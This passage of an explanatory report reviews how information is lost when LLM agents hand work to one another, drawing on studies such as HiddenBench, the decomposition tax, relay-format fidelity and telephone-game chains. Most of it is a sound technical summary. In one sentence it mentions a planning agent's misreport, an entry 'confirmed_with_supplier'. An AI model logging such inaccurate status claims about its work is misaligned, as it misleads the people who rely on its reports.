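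Both answers are accurate and one bit long, but they leave the coordinator with different work. If provider X is available, the coordinator can finish immediately. If X is unavailable, another provider might still be available, so opening the record may or may not help. A "yes" to the general question doesn't name a provider, so the coordinator still has to open this one record, but doing so will complete the plan.

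Suppose, for illustration, that each record has a 40% chance of listing no provider and a 10% chance of listing each of six possible providers. The formula that Ao and colleagues derive for a shortage of one place then gives these results:

| What the 12 specialists report | Chance of finishing without opening a record | Average number of records opened |
|---|---|---|
| All report on a named provider | 72% | 0.51 |
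| All report whether any provider is available | almost 0% | 1.00 |
| Ten report on a named provider, two on any provider | 65% | 0.39 |

The mixed design finishes the plan immediately slightly less often than the first, but requires the least reading overall. Specialists with identical jobs can therefore need different reporting instructions. Ao and colleagues also prove that the reports most likely to finish a plan immediately can require much more reading afterwards. In one family of problems, this later reading grows without limit as the number of records increases, while the alternative never needs more than one further record.

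Their model also separates two ways to improve a decision. Let H be everything the coordinator currently has, including the reports. Its probability of error is

V(H) + e(H)

V(H) is the lowest error possible with that information, and e(H) is the additional error from using it badly. Thinking again about the same reports can reduce only e(H), but reading another record can reduce V(H).

In an experiment with eight service assignments, a planning agent proposed a schedule from short reports and got five right, as did a reviewer that saw the same reports. Another reviewer could open the source records, and it got all eight right after opening 2.25 on average. The researchers calculated that the planner had already made the best decision its reports allowed in every case, so reviewing them again could not improve its chances. If the planner had made an arithmetic mistake, the first reviewer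 might have fixed it. Eight cases are too few to show how often reports lack necessary information or planners make such mistakes in practice.

The theory assumes that reports are accurate and that the records do not change while the agents work. It covers what a sender leaves out, but not misreports such as the planner's entry "confirmed_with_supplier".

### Facts that agents hold but do not send

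The agents in these tests knew how the information had been divided. In ordinary work, an agent may not know that it is the only one to hold a fact. Social psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study this problem in people. In these tasks, the facts everyone shares point to a wrong choice, and the facts individuals hold privately point to the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information*, adapted the method for language models as HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks.

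In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City has supplied hotels, East Town has shelter and volunteers, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also holds one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading into the tunnel to East Town.
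- A fire has blocked the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. North Hill is still reachable by its driveway, so it is the right answer, but no leader can work this out alone.

The agents discussed each task over several rounds and then voted separately. Nobody told them that their information differed. Across 15 models, 30.1% of votes were correct after discussion, compared with 80.7% when a single agent had all the facts from the start. The best team, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, and GPT-5-Nano did not improve through discussion. Models that did well with complete information were not reliably better in teams.

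People also struggled when Li, Naito and Shirado gave three of the tasks to groups of four. They chose correctly 12.5% of the time before talking and 38.5% afterwards, while people with all the facts reached 60.4%. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 0.8% before discussion, 23.3% afterwards and 73.3% with all the facts.

Simple prompt changes helped only a little. On the same three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Longer discussions did not reliably help, as accuracy fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20. Larger teams gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one point with seven, although the tasks differed partly between team sizes.

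To find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to combine them, the researchers changed the procedure on 18 tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software adds all of an agent's facts to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

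The last row shows that both models could combine the facts once they had them. The main loss therefore occurred when agents decided what to say, which Chu and Shen would class as a failure of selection. In the structured exchange, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. Agents then stated the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The researchers introduced these steps together, so the result does not show which helped most.

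The standard prompt probably made the problem worse by telling agents to keep each response to one or two sentences. In most of the tasks, an agent had only one private fact, which would fit in a sentence, but it did not know which fact was private. If it used its two sentences on facts that everyone had, it had no room for the private one. The limit may also explain why an instruction to share everything had a modest effect. HiddenBench therefore tests how agents condense what they know under tight limits. The researchers also selected tasks in which the shared facts were misleading, so 30.1% is not an estimate of how often ordinary teams succeed.

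In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built more realistic problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code, and identified a minimal set of facts needed to solve each one. In the team version, each member held only some of those facts, and a coordinator questioned the members one at a time and made the final decision. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent that had all the facts.

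Success fell by another 19.9 points when the team members had to find the same facts in longer source documents. In one payroll problem, an agent was either told that a worker named George was paid $5,012 or had to notice it in an excerpt. An agent cannot choose to send a fact if it hasn't noticed that the fact matters. Several things changed at once in each comparison, including who made the decision and how the agents interacted, so neither drop measures the effect of message content alone.

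Park and colleagues also found that a coordinator's questions can be too narrow. In the finance problems, teams whose members spoke in turn did better than teams with a coordinator, especially when one member held most of the key facts. Broader questions, or no questions, reduced the difference and brought out more evidence. The receiver in the repair-manual test knew exactly which row it needed, but a coordinator often does not know what is missing, and a specific question can steer the sender away from it.

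### Do senders misjudge what receivers need?

One explanation for these omissions is that agents lack theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists this as a source of failure. An agent may not share critical information because it does not consider what information others lack, or it may not realise what to ask and whom.

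The value of a message depends on what its receiver already knows. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate this value for a game in which agents choose the best option from a table of ratings, and each agent sees only part of the table. If one agent shares a rating that raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, each teammate gains log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit, so the message is worth two bits. If both teammates had already known the rating, the message would be worth nothing. A sender therefore has to estimate what its teammates know, and in HiddenBench the agents had little basis for doing so until one of them spoke.

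In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) looked for this kind of failure in the traces that Cemri and colleagues labelled as inter-agent misalignment. They tried to turn each trace into a question about what one agent should have understood about another. In an example from AppWorld, a supervisor asked for account passwords, but the Spotify agent needed an access token. The resulting question was which credential the Spotify agent required and what the supervisor should have provided.

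Only 39 of the 242 traces examined (16%) could be turned into a clear question of this kind. The 242 exclude 258 traces from a mathematics system in which the other "agent" was a program that only ran code, so it had no beliefs to misjudge. Many of the remaining failures involved repetitive loops, repeated prompts or conflicting software settings. The traces came from an uneven mix of systems and models, and MetaGPT runs with GPT-4o supplied 28 of the 39 questions, so the 16% is not an estimate of how often poor theory of mind causes failure.

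Even a clear question does not establish the cause. In another of the 39 cases, a coding agent entered hours and minutes in a scheduling field that accepts only a whole hour, and a testing agent did not check the format. Ishfaq and Melo treat this as the tester's failure to account for the coder's mistaken belief. But the tester could have caught the error by checking the field, without considering what the coder believed.

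In the wider evidence, too, a sender may omit a fact because it misjudges the receiver, but the cause may also be a tight message limit, unhelpful instructions, a narrow question or the sender's failure to recognise the fact as important. HiddenBench partly supports the theory-of-mind explanation, since accuracy rose when agents were told that their information might differ. However, the structured exchange also produced a large improvement without giving agents that warning.

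Training could provide a stronger test, but the results so far don't settle the question. Ishfaq and Melo trained a small model on their 39 questions, but its weights barely changed. It gave the same answers to 28 new questions as the untrained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training works. Chen and colleagues trained three small models, which then shared more private facts and improved on all seven collaboration tests, including HiddenBench. But the training also rewarded agents for requesting and using information, so the improvement may not come from a better sense of what teammates know.

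## What is lost when a message replaces the original problem

In HiddenBench and the repair-manual tests, the experimenters divided the facts among agents in advance. But a team can also lose information when its first agent has read everything, if the others work only from what that agent wrote. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this arrangement reduces accuracy on mathematics problems. In the worst case, a model solved 55.5% of the problems with the original text in view and only 15.0% without it.

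### How the experiment works

The experiment uses pipelines, which are fixed sequences of stages. Each stage is a single language-model call with a fixed prompt, so it is simpler than an agent and cannot search for information or query an earlier stage. In the main pipeline, the first stage condenses the problem into a list of "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The second stage turns the list into arithmetic expressions, and two more stages work out the answer and put it in a set format.

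Bu and colleagues ran each pipeline in two versions. In the strict version, every stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output. In the full version, each of these stages also sees the original problem, which is re-grounding. The model, stages, prompts and maximum output length stay the same. The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy:

tax = accuracy with the problem visible − accuracy without it

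A third test gave the model the whole problem in a single call. The researchers used 21 open-weight models and 200 problems each from GSM-Hard, a benchmark of school word problems with awkward numbers, and MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems.

### How much accuracy the pipelines lose

The largest tax in the main tests was 40.5 points, for Google's gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The model solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict pipeline, 55.5% in the full pipeline and 79.5% in a single call. Of the 20 models that ran the main pipeline with the standard output limit, 17 had a tax distinguishable from zero on MATH-500 and 16 did on GSM-Hard.

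When researchers run many tests, some will show an effect by chance. Of the 118 main tests, 70 still showed a significant difference after a correction that limits the expected share of such false positives, and 54 did after a stricter correction.

The loss averaged 15.2 points when the sender condensed the problem and 3.9 points when it restated the problem in its own words. Some condensing pipelines had an extra stage, but those with the same number of stages as the restating pipelines still lost an average of 13.6 points.

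Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the gap. The re-grounded main pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, so splitting these problems usually lowered accuracy even when every stage received the original problem.

### Numbers without the relations between them

The following problem is invented:

> A library lends 40 books on Monday. On Tuesday it lends 12 fewer than on Monday, and on Wednesday 3 times as many as on Tuesday. How many books does it lend on Wednesday?

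The library lends 28 books on Tuesday and 84 on Wednesday. A first stage that lists the quantities and the question might write:

> - 40 books
> - 12 books
> - 3 times
> - Find: books lent on Wednesday

Every number in the list is correct, but the list would be the same if the library had lent 12 more books on Tuesday instead of 12 fewer, which would make the answer 156 instead of 84. The next stage can't determine from the list whether to calculate (40 − 12) × 3 or (40 + 12) × 3, and by the data-processing inequality, further reasoning about the list can't recover the missing information. An evaluator who checked only the numbers would still give this message a perfect fidelity score.

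Bu and colleagues tested a small change to the instruction. In a three-stage pipeline, they asked the sender to include "every relationship stated between them" as well as the quantities and the question. For the library, that would add "Tuesday is Monday minus 12" and "Wednesday is 3 times Tuesday". They also varied whether the sender wrote a list or prose. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in points was:

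| What the sender includes | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

For Gemma-3-12B, an extreme case, the added clause cut the tax from 36.5 to 7.0 points when the sender wrote a list. The clause also lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and three of four on GSM-Hard. Across the nine models, leaving out the relationships added an average of 6.3 points to the tax, and writing a list instead of prose added 5.2. Prose may help because a sentence, unlike a list, has to connect its numbers somehow.

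A single missing relation can change the answer to a question about a diagram. In *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-122B-A10B text versions of flowcharts and asked questions such as which boxes directly follow a given box. When they deleted one arrow that the answer depended on, the model gave the original answer in none of 148 cases. When they deleted an irrelevant arrow, it gave the original answer in 93.9% of cases. Because the deletions were deliberate, the results show how much one relation can matter but not how often a sender drops one.

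The same study had a model write the text versions from images, without knowing the questions. Retrying malformed records raised the number that passed the format check from 196 to 238 out of 240, but accuracy rose only from 22.8% to 23.5%. Accuracy was 87.1% with the flowcharts' source data. The model scored under 29% even when it looked at the images directly, so most of that gap does not come from turning the images into text. Some relations in the source data were also not labelled in the images.

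Dates, like relations, can disappear when the instruction doesn't mention them. Kyrkewood (2026), in *The Sleeping Agent*, had Claude Haiku condense long conversations for another model to use. The instruction asked for facts, causal relationships, decisions and plans, but not dates. Only 3% of dates and times survived word for word. Adding one sentence that asked for them raised this to 62%, and accuracy on questions about when something happened rose from 16% to 47%. The study covers only ten conversations.

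Summaries of company filings show a related pattern. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that comparisons, caveats and other context made up 25% of the facts in the sources it examined, but only 9% of those in the summaries.

### Checking that the missing problem is the cause

Re-grounding makes a stage's input longer, and the extra length might have helped by itself. Bu and colleagues tested this on GSM-Hard with a placebo that replaced the problem's words with blanks, leaving at most one word intact and keeping the layout and word count. Accuracy fell by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points on three models, so the placebo recovered none of the lost accuracy. Although the word count matched, on two of the models the placebo added only about 60% as many tokens as the real problem. The researchers did not run a placebo on MATH-500, where gemma-3-12B lost 40.5 points.

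Showing half of the words also recovered almost none of the tax, although the researchers had predicted at least 30%. Showing three quarters of the words recovered between 15% and 40%. Hiding one crucial relation may make a problem almost as hard to solve as hiding several.

The pipeline might also have done badly because its instructions did not suit the problems. Many MATH-500 problems depend on an equation or a geometric condition, which a request for "numerical quantities" could miss. A follow-up test used prompts rewritten without mathematical vocabulary. In a four-stage pipeline, the tax remained for four of five models, and for gemma-3-12B it rose from 35.5 points to 45.0.

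In the three-stage pipeline, however, the new wording reduced the tax by 11.5 to 35 points in each of the seven models that had one. The fall from 36.5 to 7.0 was measured in this pipeline with the mathematical wording. Part of the benefit of asking for relationships may therefore come from correcting an instruction that was poorly suited to the problems.

Randomness in the models' output does not explain the results. The main runs used a setting that makes output nearly deterministic. Bu and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B 20 times with random sampling, and the average tax was 39.2 points on MATH-500, compared with 38.0 in the main run, and 24.4 on GSM-Hard, compared with 27.5. Unreadable answers do not explain the MATH-500 results either, because the scoring software could read at least 95.5% of the answers in every pipeline run with the standard output limit.

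The full pipelines used a median of 17% more tokens than the strict ones. The researchers did not test whether a strict pipeline could do as well if it used that many extra tokens for more reasoning or a second attempt.

### Where showing the problem again helps

Bu and colleagues tested a pipeline in which the first stage restated the problem, the second condensed the restatement, and the third received the condensed message. When only one of the later stages could also see the original problem, showing it to the third worked better than showing it to the second on all seven models and both benchmarks, even though the third stage depends on the second's output.

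With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, giving every later stage the original problem again (re-grounding) raised accuracy by 25.0 points. Re-grounding only the third stage raised it by 23.5 points, while re-grounding only the second lowered it by 2.5. The second stage already had a full restatement of the problem and was still instructed to condense. Re-grounding that stage lowered accuracy for all seven models on MATH-500, by between 0.5 and 7 points, and for three models on GSM-Hard.

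The second and third stages both come after the first handoff. When the loss occurred there, re-grounding either stage helped about equally, although the researchers had predicted that re-grounding the second would help more.

Re-grounding can also limit the damage from an error. In a companion study, *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) put a false step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output. With Qwen3-14B, the strict pipeline kept 37% of its error-free accuracy. Re-grounding the next stage raised this to 76% and added about 60 tokens per problem to a pipeline that used about 918. Re-grounding the two stages after it as well brought no further gain.

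A reviewer that received all the earlier stages' outputs still needed the original problem, because those outputs included the error. For the four models tested, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the reviewer could see the problem than when it could not. With the two Qwen models, the reviewer without the problem corrected no answers. With the other two models, that reviewer lowered accuracy by 13 and 19 points when the pipeline contained no inserted error.

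Some pipelines lose little accuracy that re-grounding could recover. The companion study included a pipeline with three stages, one each for understanding the problem, solving it and giving the answer. When no error was inserted, re-grounding did not change this pipeline's accuracy with Qwen3-14B, and on all four models its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a single call.

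Hiding the original question can also reduce the effect of misleading content in the prompt. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had an early Claude model break questions into smaller ones. It scored 85.6% when it answered them all in one context and 81.8% when it answered each in a separate context. The second method also used more calls, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the question. But when the prompt contained a misleading influence, such as a suggested wrong answer, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with separate contexts and by 16.0 with a shared one. Giving every stage the original question would expose each of them to that influence again.

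### A rule that failed its test

Bu and colleagues also tried to predict from the prompts alone which stage would incur the tax. They predicted that a stage would incur it if it received a condensed message and was allowed to write only an expression. They expected a stage that could reason step by step to avoid the tax, because it could work out what was missing.

Before running two new pipelines, the researchers set their predictions and the conditions that would refute their rule. Four of the predictions differed from those of a simpler rule based only on whether the sender condensed. Three of the four were wrong, and the fourth could not be scored.

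One of the new pipelines had two condensing handoffs, one before a stage that could only write expressions and the other before a stage that could reason. The reasoning stage gained more from re-grounding on all four models. With gemma-3-12B, it gained 46 points, compared with 9 for the restricted stage. The reasoning stage also solved the problem, which may be why it needed more information. Being allowed to reason did not make up for the missing facts. Developers can find which handoff in their own pipeline reduces accuracy most by re-grounding one stage at a time and measuring the change.

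### What newer models and other tasks show

The three newest models in the study still paid the tax on MATH-500. The figures below are for the main pipeline.

| Model | Problem hidden from later stages | Problem visible | Single call | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% | 37.0 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 22.5 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 10.0 points |

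Asking for relationships lowered the tax on all three, and re-grounding again worked best after the lossy handoff. Unlike most of the older models, gemma-4-12B was affected more by the receiver's restriction than by the sender's instruction. In the pipelines that varied both factors, restricting the receiver to writing expressions added 14.3 points to its tax, while having the sender condense added only 1.3.

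All the models in the study have between 1 billion and 24 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much the largest current models would lose. Both main benchmarks are mathematical. On a task about the last letters of words, two models lost fewer points than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons, for example 7.5 instead of 27.0. The strict pipeline also shows each stage only the previous stage's output, so the measured loss includes the effect of losing the earlier history. None of the widely used frameworks that Bu and colleagues examined in the companion study hides this much by default.

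More capable agents can also leave out part of the original task. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reports that some orchestrators, including one running Claude Opus 4.8, did not always give subagents the context they needed, such as domain rules, test conditions or the required input and output format. A single agent that reads the task file itself has no such handoff.

In other work, a report can be better than the full record. *RobotUse* (2026) describes a system in which subagents repeatedly attempt parts of a robot's task and report the results to a main agent. The system succeeded in 45.0% of 120 runs. A single agent that kept every attempt in its context succeeded in 40.8%, only five fewer runs, and used 4.9 times as many tokens. Tran and Kiela likewise found that a single agent did better than a pipeline when they masked a little of its context, but worse when they masked a lot.

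## What happens over a chain of handoffs

When work passes through several agents, each one can lose something that the previous one kept. The simplest way to predict the total loss is to measure one hop and compound it. If each hop keeps a share r of the items it receives, the share left after n hops is:

rⁿ

A chain that keeps 95% of the information at each handoff would keep about 74% after six handoffs (0.95⁶), while one that keeps 80% at each handoff would keep about 26%.

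The model assumes that every hop keeps the same share of what reaches it. That fails if some items are easier to lose than others, because those items disappear early and later hops then keep a larger share. The model also assumes that no later agent restores a dropped item, which is reasonable when agents see only the previous message and cannot guess what is missing.

Information theory gives an exact result that does not depend on equal losses. Let Y be the correct answer, M₀ the source record and M₁ to M_L the messages in a chain of L hops, with each agent working only from the message before it. Ao and colleagues prove that the chain raises the lowest achievable log loss by a sum with one term for each hop:

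I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_L₋₁ | M_L)

Each term is the information about the answer that one hop loses. A term is zero when the hop copies its input exactly, so the number of hops alone does not determine how much a chain loses.

### A relay with twelve known facts

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) measured the loss at each hop of a six-hop chain. A program generated task briefs about software migrations, incident response and logistics, each containing twelve invented facts. A software brief might name the ticket's owner, set a deadline, give the old and new port numbers and prohibit a certain kind of rollback. The first agent was told to reissue the complete brief as a handoff in a set format. Each later agent had the same instruction but saw only the previous agent's message. The experiment therefore tests copying, although the first agent also had to convert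 the brief into the set format.

Zeng compared five formats:

- free prose
- precise prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word
- JSON with six fixed fields, such as people, quantities and prohibitions
- triples, with a subject, a relation and an object on each line
- key-value lines, with a separate label for each fact and no fixed set of labels

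A model that saw only the message answered twelve questions about it, and software scored the message's fidelity by comparing the answers with the original facts. The same strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered the questions in every test, so differences in score between relays do not come from using different models to answer.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash also served as the strong relay, on 100 briefs. After six hops it had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. Precise prose kept all of them with 143 tokens per message, and JSON kept 99.8% with 194. Key-value lines had the lowest score, 97.3%, and nearly all of their loss occurred at the first hop. Losing 2.7% at every hop would have left 85% of the facts. Only free prose declined steadily, and it lost just 0.4 percentage points between the first hop and the sixth.

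Agents in real systems usually do some work before they pass a message on. In another test with the strong relay, each agent first had to decide which item was most urgent and explain why. Software removed this analysis before forwarding the handoff. The agents wrote 24% to 53% more tokens, but any effect on fidelity was within 1.8 points.

Zeng ran the weak relay, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 50 briefs. At the end of the chain, 61% to 82% of the facts remained, depending on the format. Yet only 1% of the relay's JSON messages were invalid, so a syntax check would have passed almost all of them.

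### The cost of first encoding and the later drift

The weak relay's results show how misleading it can be to compound the loss from the first hop.

| Format | Kept after hop 1 | Prediction for hop 6 (r⁶) | Kept after hop 6 | Points lost after hop 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 96.2% | 79% | 81.7% | 14.5 |
| JSON | 80.0% | 26% | 75.3% | 4.7 |
| Triples | 81.9% | 30% | 61.2% | 20.7 |
| Key-value lines | 76.5% | 20% | 62.3% | 14.2 |

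The prediction is close for precise prose but far too low for the other three formats. JSON kept 80.0% of the facts at the first hop. At that rate, only 26% would remain after six hops, but JSON lost just 4.7 more points. Free prose, which is not in the table, lost 21.8 points after the first hop, the most of any format.

Zeng explains the pattern with two separate processes. The first agent has to turn a prose brief into the required format, and a small model loses facts when the format is rigid. This encoding cost arises once. Later agents receive a message that is already in the right format and only have to reproduce it. Their errors cause a slower drift that continues at every hop. A formula that separates the two is:

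share kept after n hops = e × dⁿ⁻¹

Here e is the share that survives the first encoding, and d is the average share that each later hop keeps. Zeng's figures imply e = 0.80 and d ≈ 0.988 for JSON, and e = 0.962 and d ≈ 0.968 for precise prose. A one-hop test would favor precise prose by 16 points. After six hops its lead was 6.3 points, which could be due to chance. If the same rates continued, JSON would overtake precise prose at about the tenth hop. Zeng gives a similar estimate but warns that it goes beyond the six hops tested.

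Losing difficult facts at the first hop would not fully explain why JSON drifted less afterwards, because key-value lines lost about as much at that hop and then drifted three times as far. Among facts that were correct after the first hop, 94% were still correct after the sixth with JSON, compared with 74% to 85% for the other formats. Zeng suggests that fixed fields help by giving each fact a stable place. However, JSON was the only format with fixed fields, and models may handle it better because they saw so much of it in training.

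Zeng did not measure how well the model that answered the questions could read the original briefs, so some of the apparent encoding loss may come from that model. A simpler score, which only checks whether each fact's original wording appears in the message, shows a similar pattern. On that score, JSON fell from 84.2% to 80.0% between the first and sixth hops, and precise prose fell from 94.7% to 81.5%. In three of the formats, the weak relay scored 3 to 5 points higher on wording than on the questions. This is consistent with messages that keep the names and numbers but connect them wrongly, like the freezer price that arrived with the wrong scope.

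The strong and weak relays differ in size, model family and the software that ran them, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters. The briefs also state every fact plainly, without hedges, and the agents did not have to discover any rules for themselves.

### What happens to a planted error

A relay that copies text accurately should also reproduce its mistakes. Zeng tested this with the weak relay by changing the owner's name after the third hop. In one brief, software replaced "Felix Okafor" with "Hassan Petrov" wherever the name appeared. Each chain then continued for three more hops in two versions, one with the wrong name and one with the right name. The test could use 164 of the 200 chains, those that still contained the owner's name at the third hop.

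The wrong name was still in the final message in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In the unaltered versions, the right name survived in 86% to 100%, so the relay passed on the false name about as reliably as the true one. Key-value lines lost the error most often, but they were also among the formats that lost the most correct facts.

No agent corrected the name in any format, or could have, because nothing else in the brief indicated who the owner was. If a brief also gave the owner's email address, an agent might notice that the two did not match. Zeng did not test errors that an agent could detect this way.

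The wrong name caused no detectable loss among the other eleven facts. The experiment cannot rule out small effects, but with 95% confidence, any loss was at most 3 points for triples, 6 for precise prose, 10 for key-value lines and 13 for free prose. For JSON, the estimate was a slight benefit, which Zeng attributes to chance.

An owner's name is also unusual in that no other item in the brief depends on it. Errors do more harm when later agents build on them, as happened with the false step in the mathematics pipelines. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that most of the failures its pipelines could not recover from began with a flawed plan in the first step. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the planning agent's error rate was 22.0% with Claude and 28.6% with GPT-4o.

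### The earlier telephone-game studies

Earlier experiments with chains of language models found much larger changes. These experiments resemble the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. Psychologists have run similar experiments with chains of people since the 1930s.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts written by people through chains of 50 agents. In each chain, every agent had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers did not count facts. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and looked for "attractors", values towards which texts move from different starting points. To estimate how strong an attractor was, they fitted a line:

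final value = a + s × initial value

If s is close to zero, the starting text has little influence on the result. The pull was stronger with more open-ended instructions, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Drift can therefore have a direction, and averaging the results of several chains would not remove it, because the chains may all move the same way.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured factual accuracy as models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round through Thai, the car's value had become a $50,000 fine for a bus. By the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation.

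For news articles translated by Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell roughly four times as fast through Thai as through French. Accuracy here is the share of statements in the new text that the original supports, so alterations and additions lower it, but omissions may not. In the most complex chains, which used two models and passed each text through four other languages in every round, accuracy fell to 5.4% after ten rounds and 4% after 100.

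This distortion depended heavily on the setup in Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, although they call it unavoidable. Stricter translation prompts preserved more facts, as did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. With the temperature close to zero and French as the second language, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised, much as it did with the strong relay's key-value messages. Unlike in Zeng's study, each agent had to translate the text into another language.

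*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 social simulations with language models, argues more broadly that the prompt often decides the result. The audit repeated a telephone game with 15 agents whose original prompt told them to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning drifted significantly faster. The audit found no significant difference between these agents and others told to be as inaccurate as possible, although the result was close enough to the usual threshold (p = 0.079) that a real difference remains plausible. The audit measured overall similarity of meaning, which can stay high even when one important number changes.

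The audit objects to researchers presenting such results as natural social behaviour. In a working system, the designer chooses the prompt and can legitimately include an instruction to be accurate. But the objection limits what Zeng's experiment shows, because even the agents writing free prose were told to reissue the complete handoff. The strong relay's 97.3% is evidence about agents given that instruction, and agents that decide for themselves what to mention may lose far more.

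### Why accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5%

The first version of the paper by Ao and colleagues, from March 2026, appears to contradict the strong relay's results. In it, GPT-4.1 mini answered 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, through chains of different lengths.

| Agents in the chain | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
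| 5 | 22.5% |

The longest chain did no better than chance, since guessing among four options would give 25%. The reasoning model o4-mini's score also fell, from 89.9% with one agent to 37.0% with three.

The instructions explain much of the fall. In the three-agent chain, the first agent saw the question and the four options. Its prompt told it to write two or three paragraphs about what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant, but not to answer. The second agent received only this analysis and had to reason through the choices. The third saw only the second agent's reasoning and picked a letter.

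No agent was told to copy the question or the options. An analysis might correctly say that a question is about the causes of a war and requires knowledge of European history, yet leave out which cause option C names. The next agent could then know the correct cause but have no way to match it to a letter. Zeng therefore attributes the collapse to stages that transform the content, whereas the relay agents only had to reproduce it. This explanation fits the prompts, but no experiment has run the same questions through both kinds of chain.

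The fall does not follow the rⁿ model either. A single agent scored 65.7 points above chance and a chain of two scored 16.2 points above it, so the first handoff removed about three quarters of the advantage over guessing. Adding a third agent made little difference. These results are closer to those of the mathematics pipelines in the previous section, where one condensing handoff could cause most of the loss.

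On 50 of the questions, chains of three agents were right 75.2% of the time when they passed on a probability for each option, compared with 58.1% when they passed on prose. This gain of 17 points cannot be credited to the format alone, because the first agent's job also changed. To write the probabilities, it had to estimate the answer while it could still see the question, which the prose prompt had told it not to do.

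### How the arrangement of agents changes the loss

In many systems, one agent sends work to several others, or several report to one that combines their results, rather than forming a simple chain. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these arrangements differ in what information they lose, using 900 tasks from software engineering, system operations and data engineering. The agents produced plans and other work, so they condensed and transformed messages as well as copying them.

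For 232 of the tasks, the researchers put a unique identifier, such as the code for a data policy, in the first agent's instructions. They searched the agents' messages for that exact string. The score is the furthest layer of the network at which the string appeared, divided by the total number of layers it could cross. A score of 100% means that the string reached the last layer.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
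|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 75.9% | 83.9% | 97.4% | 48.3% |
| Branching tree | 77.4% | 76.1% | 91.1% | 49.3% |
| Several agents report to one | 49.4% | 64.4% | 81.7% | 20.7% |
| Every agent linked to every other | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other networks with loops | 96.2% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 90.4% |

All four models did worst when several agents reported to one. To check that longer paths were not the cause, Mazumder and colleagues looked at single hops where the sender's message contained the identifier. In chains, the receiver's output omitted it in 3% of cases with Qwen and 40% with Llama, with the other two models in between. When several agents reported to one, the figures were 16% and 65%.

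Across the four models, 90 runs in the merging arrangement lost the identifier before the end. According to the logs, in 47 of them the merging agent received it from at least one other agent and left it out. In 21, the merging agent kept it and a later agent dropped it. In the other 22, it never reached the merging agent, almost always because the first agent had not put it in any message.

In one of the 47 cases, an agent passed on a data policy that required the team to keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The merging agent combined this message with two others into an implementation plan that covered the data pipeline and its hosting but mentioned neither requirement. Mazumder and colleagues conclude that a merging agent tends to discard a constraint that only one of its sources mentions. Something similar happened in HiddenBench, where the decisive facts were often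 known to only one member of the team.

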